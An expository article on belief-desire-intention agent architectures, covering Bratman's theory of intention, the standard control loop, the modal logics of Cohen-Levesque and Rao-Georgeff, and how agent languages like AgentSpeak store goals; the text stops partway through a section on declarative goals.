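# How belief-desire-intention agents represent goals, and what they leave open about desires

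## Beliefs, desires, intentions and the agent's control loop

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a way of designing and describing an artificial agent, meaning a program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses what to do. The agent has beliefs about the world, desires that give it something to aim at, and intentions, which are the things it has committed to doing. The model grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on human planning in the 1980s, and computer scientists soon built software on it. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport that ran as many as seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and several more to coordinate them.

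These terms have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech. A belief is anything the agent takes to be true of the world, even if it is false. A desire is a state or action that the agent has some motivation to bring about. Desires may conflict, and some may be impossible to satisfy. A goal is a desire, or some other motivation, that the agent has adopted for pursuit. Theorists usually require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another and, as far as the agent believes, achievable. An intention is a goal or plan that the agent has committed to, and it guides and limits the agent's later deliberation.

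Researchers differ on whether to separate desires from goals. Rao and Georgeff do so because an agent may have many desires at once that cannot all come true. de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey of how programmers build such agents, use "goals" and "desires" for the same thing. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, go from desires to intentions without a separate stage for goals.

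Agiollo and Omicini distinguish three senses of "BDI". In the philosophical sense, it is a theory of how people decide and act. In the logical sense, it is a family of formal languages with operators for believing, desiring and intending, for stating how a rational agent's attitudes must fit together. In the programming sense, it is a software design in which beliefs, desires and intentions (or close equivalents) are data structures. So the sentence "the robot desires a charged battery" might describe a state of mind, a formula or an entry in a list, and what is true of one may not be true of the others. Rao and Georgeff, who worked on both the logic and the software, warned that an agent could not just run a theorem prover on the logic, because the proof might take unlimited time and the agent has to act.

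### Why intentions are a separate ingredient

People often explain an action by citing only a desire and a belief. For example, a woman walks to the bookstore because she wants a certain book and believes that the store sells it. Some philosophers concluded that an intention is just the right combination of desires and beliefs. Bratman rejected this view in *Two Faces of Intention*. "We are planning creatures," he wrote. People settle in advance on what they will do, and sometimes they settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs leave equally attractive. In that case, those desires and beliefs don't determine which option the person chose, so something else has to record that the choice has been made.

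A defender of the reduction could reply that once the woman has chosen the bookstore, she also believes that she will go there, and perhaps her intention is just this new belief together with the old desire. Bratman's case therefore rests mostly on what an intention does after the choice. Bratman (1987), the book that develops his theory, treats intentions as parts of larger plans that are usually incomplete, and holds that these plans play a distinct role in later reasoning.

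*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives an example of how an intention directs reasoning. Suppose a woman decides to read a particular book today. Before deciding, she might have gone on weighing her wish to read it against a walk or a film. Now that the matter is settled, she has to work out how to get the book, either by borrowing it from the library or by buying it.

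Her intention also rules out options, and how much it rules out depends on how far she has filled in the plan. If she plans to buy the book and pay in cash, she can no longer consider spending all her cash at lunch. If she hasn't decided how to pay, the expensive lunch is still possible, since she could buy the book with a credit card. She can also build on the intention by assuming, when she thinks about her evening, that she will have the book.

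*BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) presents Bratman's contrast between desires and intentions in his own terms. Both are "pro-attitudes", attitudes that motivate action, but a desire only might influence conduct, while an intention controls it. An intention also has inertia, meaning that the agent does not reconsider it without a reason, such as having achieved the aim, come to think it impossible, or given up the larger aim it served.

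In decision theory, an agent works out the expected value of every available course of action and picks the best. Bratman and colleagues grant that this might suit a reasoner with unlimited computing power. A real agent needs time to calculate, and the longer it takes, the more likely it is that the world will change and make its starting assumptions wrong. Holding on to earlier decisions saves time because it leaves the agent with fewer options to compare and a narrower problem to solve.

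Rao and Georgeff's Sydney system saves computation in the same way. One of its agents computes a landing order for the approaching aircraft. The agent keeps to this order until all the aircraft have landed, or until it no longer believes that the next one can make its assigned time, even though any shift in the wind is strictly a reason to compute the order again.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a complex enough combination of desires and beliefs could fill every role Bratman gives intentions. The engineering argument for intentions doesn't depend on the answer. A program with limited time needs to store the result of its last decision, and Rao and Georgeff define a system's intentions as that stored result.

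### The 1988 architecture

Bratman and colleagues turned the theory into an outline for a machine. It has stores for beliefs, desires, the plans the agent has adopted, and a library of recipes the agent knows but may not be using. Four processes work on these stores. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete the agent's unfinished plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A filter then checks each proposal against the existing plans, and a deliberation process weighs the proposals that pass and turns those it selects into intentions.

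A filter that blocked every incompatible option would make the agent too stubborn, so the design includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option even though it clashes with a current plan. The paper's example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a dead display, carrying a new picture tube, and finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Turning it up clashes with the intention to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that reconsidering is worthwhile. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable. Repair is slightly better than replacement, but working that out takes more effort than the improvement is worth. In a third, a spare tube of a different type is lying nearby, and Rosie does well to ignore it.

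No setting of the override gets every such case right. A more sensitive override makes the agent waste time on fruitless deliberation, and a less sensitive one makes it miss real opportunities. The best setting depends on how fast the environment changes. *Practical Reasoning Agents*, the lecture slides for Michael Wooldridge's textbook on multiagent systems, summarises experiments in which David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared "bold" agents, which never stopped to reconsider their intentions, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered after every action. Bold agents did well when the world changed slowly. When it changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed doomed intentions and unexpected opportunities.

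The 1988 design is fairly detailed about how an agent holds and revises its plans, but it includes almost nothing about desires. None of its four processes produces one. The opportunity analyser looks for chances to satisfy desires that the agent already has. When a plan collapses, the paper supposes that the plan served some desire, which may lead to fresh deliberation if the agent still has it. The paper closes with a list of procedures that someone would have to supply before the design could run, which includes proposing new options but not acquiring new desires.

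### One pass through the loop

Later textbooks compress this design into a short program that repeats for as long as the agent runs. In the notation of *Practical Reasoning Agents*, with a few comments added, it reads:

```
1.  B := B0                    (initial beliefs)
2.  I := I0                    (initial intentions)
3.  while true do
4.      get next percept ρ     (what the sensors report)
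5.      B := brf(B, ρ)         (update beliefs)
6.      D := options(B, I)     (generate desires)
7.      I := filter(B, D, I)   (choose intentions)
8.      π := plan(B, I)        (choose a plan)
9.      execute(π)             (act)
10. end while
```

For example, a delivery robot in an office building might start with no intentions and with beliefs that include a map of the building and a stored battery reading of 25 per cent. At line 4, its sensors report that someone has put a parcel for room 214 in its tray and that the battery is down to 18 per cent.

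Line 5 applies the belief revision function, which takes the old beliefs and the new percept and returns the updated beliefs. The robot discards the old battery reading, stores the new one, and adds a belief about the parcel.

At line 6, the function `options` returns the robot's current desires. Suppose there are two: that the parcel be in room 214 and that the battery be full. The robot cannot act on both at once, because room 214 is on the second floor and the charging dock is in the basement. The set can still contain both, because desires are allowed to conflict.

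The filter in line 7 has to choose what the robot will do first. Suppose the robot believes that the trip to room 214 will use six points of charge. It could then deliver the parcel first and still reach the dock, or charge first and deliver afterwards. Its beliefs don't determine the order, so it needs a further rule. If the programmer has given deliveries priority whenever the battery will last, the filter returns a single intention, to get the parcel to room 214, and the robot is now committed to it.

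In line 8, the robot looks for a way to carry out the intention, usually by taking a ready-made recipe from the plan library. Here the recipe is to take the lift to the second floor, follow the corridor and hand over the parcel. The robot carries out the recipe in line 9, and the loop starts again. The battery now reads 12 per cent, the tray is empty, and the filter drops the delivery because the robot has made it. This time line 6 returns only the desire for a full battery, which becomes the new intention, and the robot heads for the basement.

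In this simplest form, the robot runs each plan to the end without observing its surroundings. If the lift breaks down halfway through, the robot keeps sending it commands. *Practical Reasoning Agents* fixes this in stages. The improved loop takes in a new percept after every action and makes a new plan if the current one no longer works. It also stops when the robot believes that it has achieved its intention or that it cannot. The last version adds a test, called reconsider, that determines whether to run lines 6 and 7 again before the plan is finished, which serves much the same purpose as Rosie's override. All these changes affect when the agent deliberates, but not how the options function works.

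### What line 6 leaves open

What the standard account gives for that function is its type, which is to say what kind of thing goes in and what kind comes out:

options : ℘(Bel) × ℘(Int) → ℘(Des)

Bel, Int and Des stand for all the beliefs, intentions and desires the agent could have, and ℘ means "the set of all subsets of". So the function takes a set of beliefs and a set of intentions and returns a set of desires. Many functions fit that description, including one that always returns the empty set, which gives a robot that never wants anything. Another makes the robot want to collect umbrellas whenever its battery reading is an even number. The delivery robot's two desires were sensible only because they were chosen to suit the example.

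According to *Practical Reasoning Agents*, the option generation function should not return an option that the agent believes is impossible. This condition rules out some options but doesn't generate any.

Other versions of the loop change the inputs but still leave open how desires are generated. In Rao and Georgeff's interpreter, the option generator reads a queue of events and returns a list of options, and the programmer decides how it gets from one to the other. Rao and Georgeff also remark that an agent has no direct control over its desires, so they let it commit only to intentions. Rens and Moodley (2018), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, rename the function "wish" and describe it as working from the agent's beliefs, its current intentions and "possibly its innate motives". But the type they give, wish : B × I → D, takes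 only beliefs and intentions as inputs, so the programmer must build any motives into the function itself.

The trouble comes partly from a shift in vocabulary. For Bratman and colleagues, an option is something the agent might do, and a desire is one of the things that make that option worth considering. *Practical Reasoning Agents* treats the two as the same, with "options (= desires)" as the output of line 6. As a result, one function has two jobs. It must find ways to carry out what the agent already intends, which is planning, and computer scientists have many methods for it. It must also generate desires that serve no existing intention, and the loop offers no method for doing that.

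Any weakness in the options function affects which intentions the agent can form. The usual definition of the filter requires that filter(B, D, I) ⊆ I ∪ D, meaning that every intention the agent has after filtering was already an intention or is among its current desires. Apart from the intentions it started with, then, an agent can only intend what the options function has generated. The filter can remove a foolish desire, but it can't add one that the options function failed to generate.

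That leaves three questions about the delivery robot. One is why it wants a full battery or a delivered parcel at all. It may have derived one desire from another, a programmer may have entered both, or they may have some other source.

The loop also leaves open how strong each desire is. Line 6 returns a set, which has no ranking, so nothing in D records that the robot wants the delivery more than the charge. The programmer's rule at line 7 had to stand in for that ranking. A neglected desire also can't build up over time without an added mechanism, because the old D is not an input to the new one.

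The last concerns how context affects desires. Line 6 takes beliefs as input, so circumstances can affect what the robot wants, but the type doesn't specify how. Suppose room 214 is locked on Sunday. The robot might stop wanting to deliver the parcel, still want to but postpone it, or still want to but have a stronger consideration override the desire. In all three cases the parcel stays in the tray on Sunday, but the robot's behavior may differ on Monday, when someone unlocks the door.

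## What the logics say about desires, goals and intentions

The type of the options function allows for a robot that has no desires, and for one whose desires depend on whether its battery reading is even. A logic might narrow this down by stating which combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions a rational agent may have. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) and Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) each turn Bratman's theory into such a logic. They differ on what an intention is and how time works, but both rely on possible worlds.

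### Possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way that things might be. Logicians call the worlds compatible with an agent's beliefs its belief-accessible worlds, and they define belief as truth in all of them. Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel in its tray and doesn't know whether the lift is working. It has the parcel in all of its belief-accessible worlds, but the lift works in some and is broken in others. So the robot believes that it has the parcel, but it believes neither that the lift works nor that it is broken.

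Goals work the same way, but use the goal-accessible worlds, which are those the agent is aiming for. A statement is a goal if it is true in all of them. If the parcel reaches room 214 in every such world, delivery is a goal. If the robot gets there at noon in some of them and at one o'clock in others, it has no goal about the time.

Three rules come up throughout this literature. For goals, they are:

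```
K:              if Goal(p) and Goal(p → q), then Goal(q)
D:              if Goal(p), then not Goal(not p)
Necessitation:  if p is a logical truth, then Goal(p)
```

K and necessitation follow from representing goals with possible worlds. If p and "p implies q" are both true in every goal world, q must be true there too, and a logical truth is true in every world. D requires the further assumption that the agent has at least one goal world. It then rules out having both p and not-p as goals, since they can't both be true in the same world. Rao and Georgeff adopt all three for goals and for intentions. For belief they add two more axioms, under which an agent is aware of what it believes and what it doesn't.

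### Building intention out of goals

Cohen and Levesque have no basic operator for intention. They define it from belief, preference, time and action. Meyer and colleagues find this surprising in a formalisation of Bratman, who had argued that intentions do not reduce to other attitudes. The preference operator picks out which of the futures the agent believes possible it has chosen. The original name for it was GOAL, but Meyer and colleagues rename it Pref, and their slightly simplified version of the definitions comes to this:

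```
AGoal(p)  =  Pref(eventually p) and Bel(not p)
PGoal(p)  =  AGoal(p), and AGoal(p) lasts until
             Bel(p) or Bel(never p)
Intend(p) =  PGoal(p), and Bel(at some point the agent
             does something after which p is true)
```

The robot has an achievement goal (AGoal) that the parcel be in room 214 if the parcel ends up there in every future the robot has chosen and the robot believes that it isn't there yet. The goal is persistent (PGoal) if the robot will keep it until it believes either that the parcel has arrived or that it never will. The robot intends the delivery if it has this persistent goal and also believes that some action of its own will get the parcel there.

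The original definition also lets an agent drop a goal under one further condition, which it leaves unspecified. Meyer and colleagues illustrate why this condition is needed with a student who comes home late without his key and plans to climb the wall of his dormitory. Another student then arrives and opens the door. The first student hasn't climbed the wall and still could, so without the extra condition he would have to keep the goal of climbing it. But Meyer and colleagues left the condition out of their own version, because it is hard to prove much beyond particular cases when the condition could be anything.

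Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin found a problem with the above definition of an achievement goal. Under that definition, an agent that has sent a message can still have the achievement goal that the message arrive, even if the agent believes it will never learn whether the message arrived. Herzig and Longin therefore require the agent to aim at *believing* p.

In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel (2005) reports more damaging objections from Munindar Singh. Under the logic, an agent cannot intend the same action twice in a row. A persistent goal must concern something the agent currently believes to be false, and an agent that has just knocked on a door believes that a knock has just happened, so it cannot intend to knock again. Singh also showed that the logic does not let an agent maintain several intentions at once, and that a central theorem implies the agent's goals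 will come about even if it never tries to achieve them. Creel repairs the definitions by adding an operator for the agent's expectations.

### Three operators and a tree of choices

Rao and Georgeff stay closer to Bratman and make intention a basic operator alongside belief and goal. Cohen and Levesque give each possible world a single future, but Rao and Georgeff treat a world as a tree with one past and many branches ahead, which are the courses of action still open. This separates uncertainty about the facts, represented by several belief worlds, from choices, represented by several branches within each of those worlds. A statement is "optional" if it comes true along at least one branch and "inevitable" if it comes true along all of them.

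The Sydney air-traffic system, as Rao and Georgeff describe it in their 1995 article, illustrates how the logic represents beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent responsible for one aircraft doesn't know the wind speed at the next point on the route, so it has one belief world for each possible wind speed. The branches in each world are the trajectories the aircraft could fly within its speed and altitude limits. The desire worlds come from pruning every branch that doesn't bring the aircraft in at the desired time. The intention worlds come from pruning again to keep only the branches that are best for fuel consumption, aircraft performance and so on.

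Axioms relate the operators to one another. If the agent intends that something be an option, it must also have that as a goal. If it intends to perform a basic action now, it performs the action, which may fail. Meyer and colleagues think this axiom is rather strict, since an agent might reasonably postpone what it intends. An agent must also eventually drop each of its intentions, whether or not it has succeeded, so that it can't put things off forever.

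By 1995 Rao and Georgeff no longer recommended any single set of axioms. They described twelve ways the sets of worlds can relate to one another and left the designer to choose the one that suits the application.

### Fitting goals to beliefs

An agent shouldn't pursue what it thinks is out of reach. Logicians call a rule like this a realism constraint, and there are three well-known versions. Cohen and Levesque use the one called realism, which Rao and Georgeff replaced with strong realism. Weak realism comes from their 1991 companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*.

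| Constraint | Condition | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | If the agent believes p, then p is a goal | Whatever it takes to be settled is among its goals |
| Strong realism | If p is a goal, the agent believes that p is an option | It must be sure that some course of action leads to room 214 |
| Weak realism | If p is a goal, the agent does not believe that not-p is inevitable | It must not be sure that room 214 is out of reach |

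Suppose the lift is the only way up and the robot can't tell whether it is working. Weak realism lets the robot have the delivery as a goal, because the lift works in some of its belief worlds. Strong realism rules the goal out, because in other belief worlds the lift is broken and no branch leads to the second floor. For a robot that has to try things to find out whether they work, weak realism looks like the better rule.

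The oddest consequence comes from realism, the requirement that the agent choose its preferred futures from among those it believes possible. If a robot believes the sun will rise tomorrow, the sun rises in all the futures it believes possible, and so in all the ones it has chosen. The robot therefore prefers that the sun rise. Since the sun isn't up yet, sunrise also meets the definition of an achievement goal. One can defend this by reading "prefer" as "accept as part of the future I have settled on", but then the operator has little to do with wanting.

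None of the three constraints is plausible for desires. People want things they believe impossible, such as the return of a dead friend, which violates strong and weak realism. They also fail to want things they believe inevitable, such as their own death, which violates realism. Strong and weak realism may still be reasonable rules for goals, since goals differ from desires partly in that the agent believes them achievable. But a realism constraint can only screen desires the agent already has.

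### The pain at the dentist's

A woman intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt, but she doesn't seem to intend the pain. She would be pleased if the filling turned out to be painless, and she wouldn't then look for pain somewhere else. A program that treated every foreseen side effect as a goal might turn down the anaesthetic. Both logics aim to avoid this result, known as the side-effect problem.

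In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt also has pain as a goal. Every future she believes possible in which she has the filling contains pain. The futures she has chosen are among these, so she prefers, in the logic's sense, that she will be in pain. She isn't in pain yet, so pain is an achievement goal as well. But an intention must be a persistent goal, one she would keep until she believed it achieved or impossible. If she read about a painless method next week, she would drop the goal of pain without having suffered any or thinking it impossible. Pain is therefore not a persistent goal, and she doesn't intend it.

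Rao and Georgeff object that the solution fails if she will always believe that fillings hurt. Their objection seems right, because whether she intends the pain today shouldn't depend on whether she might change her mind about that next week.

Rao and Georgeff's own solution is strong realism, which requires every belief world to have a goal world that is a pruned version of it. There may also be goal worlds that correspond to nothing the woman believes possible, and the filling can be painless in one of these. Pain is then not true in all her goal worlds, so it isn't a goal, however firmly she expects it. This is the right answer, but it is reached in a peculiar way, because she must aim in part at a world that she is certain she is not in. She can still reason from what she believes, and Rao and Georgeff suggest that she take along a strong painkiller.

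The solution covers consequences that the agent only believes will follow, not those that follow by logic. "The tooth is filled" logically implies "the tooth is filled or pulled". By necessitation the woman has that implication as a goal, and by K she then has the goal that her tooth be filled or pulled. Rao and Georgeff accept this as a case of logical omniscience, a general fault of possible-worlds logics, in which agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs and have every logical consequence of their goals as a goal. They note that giving up K and necessitation could partly cure it, but they keep both.

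### When the agent may give up

A realism constraint applies at a single moment. To describe how an agent behaves over time, Rao and Georgeff add one of three axioms, which they call commitment strategies. Each one states how long an agent keeps an intention that p inevitably come true:

```
Blind:          until it believes p
Single-minded:  until it believes p, or no longer believes
                that p is an option
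Open-minded:    until it believes p, or no longer has
                the option of p as a goal
```

If a fire door seals off the second floor while the delivery robot is on its way, a blindly committed robot keeps trying. A single-minded robot gives up once it notices the door. So does an open-minded one, because strong realism stops it from having as a goal what it no longer believes to be an option. If the way is clear but the sender cancels the delivery and the robot stops having it as a goal, the single-minded robot still carries on to room 214, and only the open-minded robot may turn back. Designers can also mix the strategies. Rao and Georgeff single out an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means, so that it can change its aims without repeatedly reconsidering how to reach them.

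They also prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. The agent keeps its intention to achieve p until it believes p, and the axiom against putting things off says that it can't keep any intention forever, so at some point it must believe p. The robot behind the fire door must therefore come to believe that the parcel has arrived. If we also assume that its beliefs are always true, the parcel really does arrive, so the axioms must have ruled out the case of the fire door from the start.

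Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the proof never uses the axiom connecting intention to action, so the result is the same whether or not the agent does anything intentionally. A further theorem addresses this limitation by considering a single-minded agent that performs only actions it intends and keeps its beliefs about what it will achieve after each action. Such an agent will come to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are also true, it will have succeeded.

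Branching time also helps with the Little Nell problem, another puzzle about commitment. A rescuer intends to save a girl in mortal danger. He is confident in his plan, so he believes that she will be safe and therefore sees no need to rescue her. Blocking this reasoning takes some care in a logic with a single future. In a branching logic, the rescuer believes only that she ends up safe on some branches. She dies on others, so he has no reason to drop the intention.

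Of the three strategies, only the open-minded one lets an agent drop an intention because what it wants has changed. The robot turns back because the delivery is no longer a goal, but no axiom covers how a cancelled order, or anything else, brings about that change.

### Putting desires through the same axioms

In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (2002), Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg complained that desires "have always been the Cinderella of the BDI trinity". They wrote that most formal models contain either desires or goals but not both, and that even an operator called "desire" tends to behave like a goal. Their example is a 2000 book by Michael Wooldridge, which first allows desires to be inconsistent and later adds an axiom that rules this out.

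Dignum and colleagues slightly overstate their complaint when they write that Rao and Georgeff say nothing about desires in the 1991 report on their logic. Rao and Georgeff do describe goals there as consistent desires that the agent has chosen, though the logic has no operator for the desires the agent didn't choose. The problem is clearer in their 1995 article, where they allow desires to conflict in a footnote but on the next page adopt axiom D for desires, which rules out wanting both p and not-p.

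Axiom D is wrong for desires because it rules out conflicting ones. A man who is trying to quit smoking, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to have one. But removing only this axiom makes the logic worse, because it then implies that he wants everything. An agent is taken to want whatever is true in all of its desire worlds. No world satisfies both of the man's desires, so he has no desire worlds, and every statement counts as true in all of them.

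KARO, a later logic that Meyer and colleagues describe, has a separate desire operator that doesn't obey D. It defines a goal as something that the agent desires, that isn't yet true, and that the agent could bring about through some sequence of actions. This separates goals from desires, as the critics asked, but K still holds for desires. An agent with one pair of contradictory desires therefore desires everything, and its goals include everything it could bring about that isn't yet true. Meyer and colleagues say that their definition is a simplification and that one could add an operator for goals the agent has explicitly selected. For an agent with contradictory desires, that operator would have to do nearly all the selecting, because the desire condition would rule nothing out. Dignum and colleagues mention two other ways to avoid the problem. One is to give the agent a separate desire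 operator for each context, so that desires may clash between contexts but not within one. The other is to replace ordinary implication with default logic, whose rules allow exceptions.

K causes trouble even when desires don't conflict. Suppose a researcher wants to spend time with her family and wants to finish a paper. It is a logical truth that if p, then if q, then both p and q. By necessitation she desires that too, and two applications of K give:

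```
Desire(p) and Desire(q)  imply  Desire(p and q)
```

In an example from Dignum and colleagues, a woman wants to spend time with her family and also to finish a paper. They stress that the two desires are consistent. She could satisfy both by typing at the dinner table, though probably neither she nor her family would want that.

They defend K by replying that the problem comes from representing desires as activities. If the researcher's desires are for states, namely to *have spent* time with her family and to *have finished* the paper, then it is reasonable to say she wants both, because she can do one after the other.

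But this wording requires a definition of "have spent". Logicians usually turn an activity into a state with an operator, done, which means that the activity has just ended. Two activities can both have just ended only if they overlapped at least in part, which again has the researcher typing at the dinner table. If "done" means instead that the activity took place at some time in the past, then one evening with her family satisfies that desire permanently. The researcher wants each activity to happen at some time from now on, in either order. Dignum and colleagues conclude that a precise version may need explicit times or intervals. Singh's agent that couldn't knock twice had a similar problem, because it too had to treat an action as a state that was already true.

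Even with the times written in, the reply doesn't cover every case. Someone may want to own a dog and want to own a cat, but not want to own both. Owning a dog and owning a cat are already states rather than activities, and they are compatible. One could say that she wants a cat only on condition that she has no dog, but that replaces the simple operator Desire(p) with one that includes circumstances. K therefore seems a poor axiom for desires in general, although Dignum and colleagues keep it in their logic on the understanding that one interprets combined desires with care.

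Some logicians replace K with a variant that concerns belief: if p is a goal and the agent believes that p implies q, then q is a goal. Dignum and colleagues point out that under this variant, the woman at the dentist's still wants her pain.

Necessitation does the least harm. By this rule the robot wants the parcel to be either in room 214 or not in room 214, which is silly but doesn't affect what it does. Dignum and colleagues accept this as a consequence of using possible worlds. The rule causes more trouble for intentions, because the agent always intends every logical truth, which contradicts the axiom that it eventually drops each intention. Rao and Georgeff mention, for a different reason, that the axiom could be limited to intentions about actions, which would also avoid this contradiction.

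These tests rule out so much of the usual logic for desires that Dignum and colleagues wonder whether a modal operator is the right tool. The obvious alternative is to list the agent's desires as formulas. The agent then desires only what is on the list, so the smoker no longer wants his house to burn down. But an agent with "a full battery and a delivered parcel" on its list doesn't automatically want "a delivered parcel and a full battery". The designer has to add rules to restore such harmless inferences one at a time.

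### Wanting and intending

Dignum and colleagues consider and reject both candidates for a simple axiom connecting desires to intentions. If desiring something implied intending it, anyone who wanted to insult the boss would intend to do so. The smoker would also intend both to smoke and not to smoke, although both logics require an agent's intentions to be consistent.

Intending something doesn't imply desiring it either, though this converse seems more plausible. Someone may intend to finish writing a paper over the weekend and have no desire to work that weekend. A defender could answer that she must want something, such as to have the paper out of the way, and Dignum and colleagues agree that people probably don't intend things without any motivation. But the motivation may be a promise to a co-author. Even if it is a desire, it is a desire for something other than the weekend's work,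 and the proposed axiom requires her to desire the same p that she intends.

Under Rao and Georgeff's axiom, whatever the agent intends as an option is also one of its goals. This holds in the example, because the writer has adopted the weekend's work as something to pursue, whether she likes it or not. The axiom is no longer plausible if "goal" is replaced with "desire". The control loop has the same difficulty, since the weekend's work has to be in the set D before the writer can intend it. That is acceptable if the members of D are merely options, but not if they are things she wants.

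A designer can still use these axioms to specify that an agent never pursues incompatible goals or goals it believes are unachievable, and that it abandons a task only for one of a short list of reasons. Rao and Georgeff report that one can check some of these properties automatically, given a model of how the environment changes. Creel likewise treats Cohen and Levesque's theory as a specification for people who design agents, rather than a logic for agents to reason with.

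But all of these conditions apply to goals the agent already has. The robot that wants umbrellas whenever its battery reading is even can satisfy them all, as long as it believes umbrellas are available, has no goal that conflicts with collecting them, and gives up its intentions for the reasons the logics allow. No axiom in either logic distinguishes its goals from the delivery robot's.

Rao and Georgeff derive desire worlds from a decision tree, a diagram of the available choices, the chance events, the probability of each event and the payoff of each outcome. They convert the tree into possible worlds, putting the probabilities into the belief worlds and the payoffs into the desire worlds. The desires are therefore the payoffs in another notation, and whoever drew the tree supplied them. Rao and Georgeff then reduce every probability and payoff to yes or no, so the logic records whether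 the agent desires an outcome but not how much. In the Sydney system, an aircraft agent's desire to land at a certain minute also comes from outside the agent, because another agent computes the landing order and works out the arrival times.

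## How agent programs store goals and plans

In the logics, a goal is whatever holds in all the worlds an agent is aiming for. A running program can't keep sets of possible worlds in memory, so it has to store goals in another form. The first BDI systems stored a goal as a request that triggered a plan and was removed when the plan ended. Later languages added a description of the state the agent is trying to bring about, which lets the agent recognise success and keep a goal even when it has no plan for it.

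### From the Procedural Reasoning System to Jadex

Michael Georgeff, Amy Lansky and others developed the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) at SRI International in the 1980s. Programmers write recipes for particular tasks, such as getting down a corridor, and PRS chooses among them as it acts instead of computing a complete plan first. In its best-known application, PRS looked for faults in the small jets that steered the Space Shuttle. That program had more than 100 recipes, some written by shuttle mission controllers, and over 25 more for choosing among the others. It kept track of over 1,000 facts about the jets.

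In 1996 Anand Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small language meant to make it easier to study how systems like PRS relate to BDI logics. *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, by Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, describes the original language as too abstract for building real multi-agent systems. Programmers today mostly use it through Jason, an interpreter for an extended version. Jadex lets them write plans in Java. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), lists several more languages of this kind, in which an agent program typically consists of beliefs, goals and plans.

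### A plan, and what happens when it fails

An AgentSpeak plan has this form:

```
triggering event : context condition <- body
```

The triggering event is a change, such as a new belief or a new goal. The context condition is a test that the agent's beliefs must pass before the agent may use the plan. The body is a sequence of actions, changes to beliefs or further goals. A plus sign indicates something new, an exclamation mark indicates a goal, and a capital letter stands for a value to be filled in.

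Here is a small program for the delivery robot, with labels added on the left:

```
     lift(working).   ramp(open).        (initial beliefs)

d0   +parcel(R)   : true          <- !deliver(R).
d1   +!deliver(R) : lift(working) <- take_lift(R); hand_over(R).
d2   +!deliver(R) : ramp(open)    <- take_ramp(R); hand_over(R).
d3   +!deliver(R) : battery(low)  <- ask_for_help(R).
```

Languages in this family differ slightly in how they handle failure. The steps below follow the rules that Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues wrote out for a typical language in their 2002 paper, *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*.

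A sensor reports a parcel for room 214, and the robot adds the belief parcel(r214). This event matches the trigger of d0, with r214 in place of R. The context condition of d0 is always true, so the interpreter runs the body, which posts the goal !deliver(r214).

The new goal is an event that matches the triggers of d1, d2 and d3. The interpreter checks their context conditions against the robot's beliefs and rules out d3 because the battery isn't low. It picks d1 and keeps d2 as a backup.

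The robot calls the lift, but the lift never comes. A sequence fails as soon as one of its steps does, so d1 fails and the robot doesn't try to hand over the parcel in the lobby. The interpreter then checks that the robot still believes the ramp is open, and runs d2. The robot drives up the ramp and hands over the parcel. Now d2 has succeeded, so the goal has succeeded, and so has d0.

If the ramp had been closed too, the interpreter would have run out of plans, so the goal would have failed, and d0 with it. The robot would still believe it had a parcel for room 214, but d0 is triggered only when the robot acquires that belief, so nothing would restart the delivery when the ramp reopened.

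Context conditions don't prevent this, because they belong to plans. The test in d1 checks whether the lift is a sensible way to get upstairs, not whether the robot should be delivering anything. A programmer could add "the office is open" to every delivery plan, but then no plan would apply on a Sunday, and the robot would lose the goal instead of waiting for Monday.

### Goals that last only as long as their plans

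This program doesn't specify what counts as a delivered parcel. The word "deliver" has meaning for the programmer, but the interpreter uses it only as a label to match certain triggers. If someone takes the parcel from the robot's tray and carries it to room 214 while the robot waits for the lift, the robot still drives up the ramp. If the robot hands the parcel to someone in room 213, the goal still counts as achieved because every step of the plan has worked.

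Winikoff and colleagues distinguish the declarative side of a goal, a description of the state the agent seeks, from its procedural side, a set of plans for reaching that state. Existing systems kept only the procedural side, so they couldn't check whether a goal had already been achieved, had become impossible or interfered with another goal. Rao and Georgeff's theory requires an agent to drop goals that it has achieved or can't achieve, and agents written in the languages that grew out of the theory therefore couldn't meet this requirement.

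de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, draw the same distinction between "goals-to-be" and "goals-to-do". They found only goals-to-do in the earlier languages, under several names. Agent-0 has "commitments", AgentSpeak has "intentions" and 3APL has "goals", but all of these are structures built out of actions, much like plans.

The procedural design made sense because its designers meant these systems for fast-changing surroundings, where an agent has little time to deliberate. An agent also often has no use for a goal it has no procedure for, such as making the rain stop.

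Braubach and Pokahr judge PRS a little less harshly in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*. They say it checks whether a goal has already been achieved before starting any plan, so a PRS robot need not start a delivery if the parcel has already arrived. But they agree that a PRS goal exists only while the system is working on it. Once a plan has posted a goal, the plan has to wait for the outcome, and the agent cannot cancel the goal or set it aside.

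### Adding the state the agent is after

Winikoff and colleagues propose a construct that stores both sides of a goal:

```
Goal(s, P, f)     achieve s using the plans in P;
                  fail if f becomes true
```

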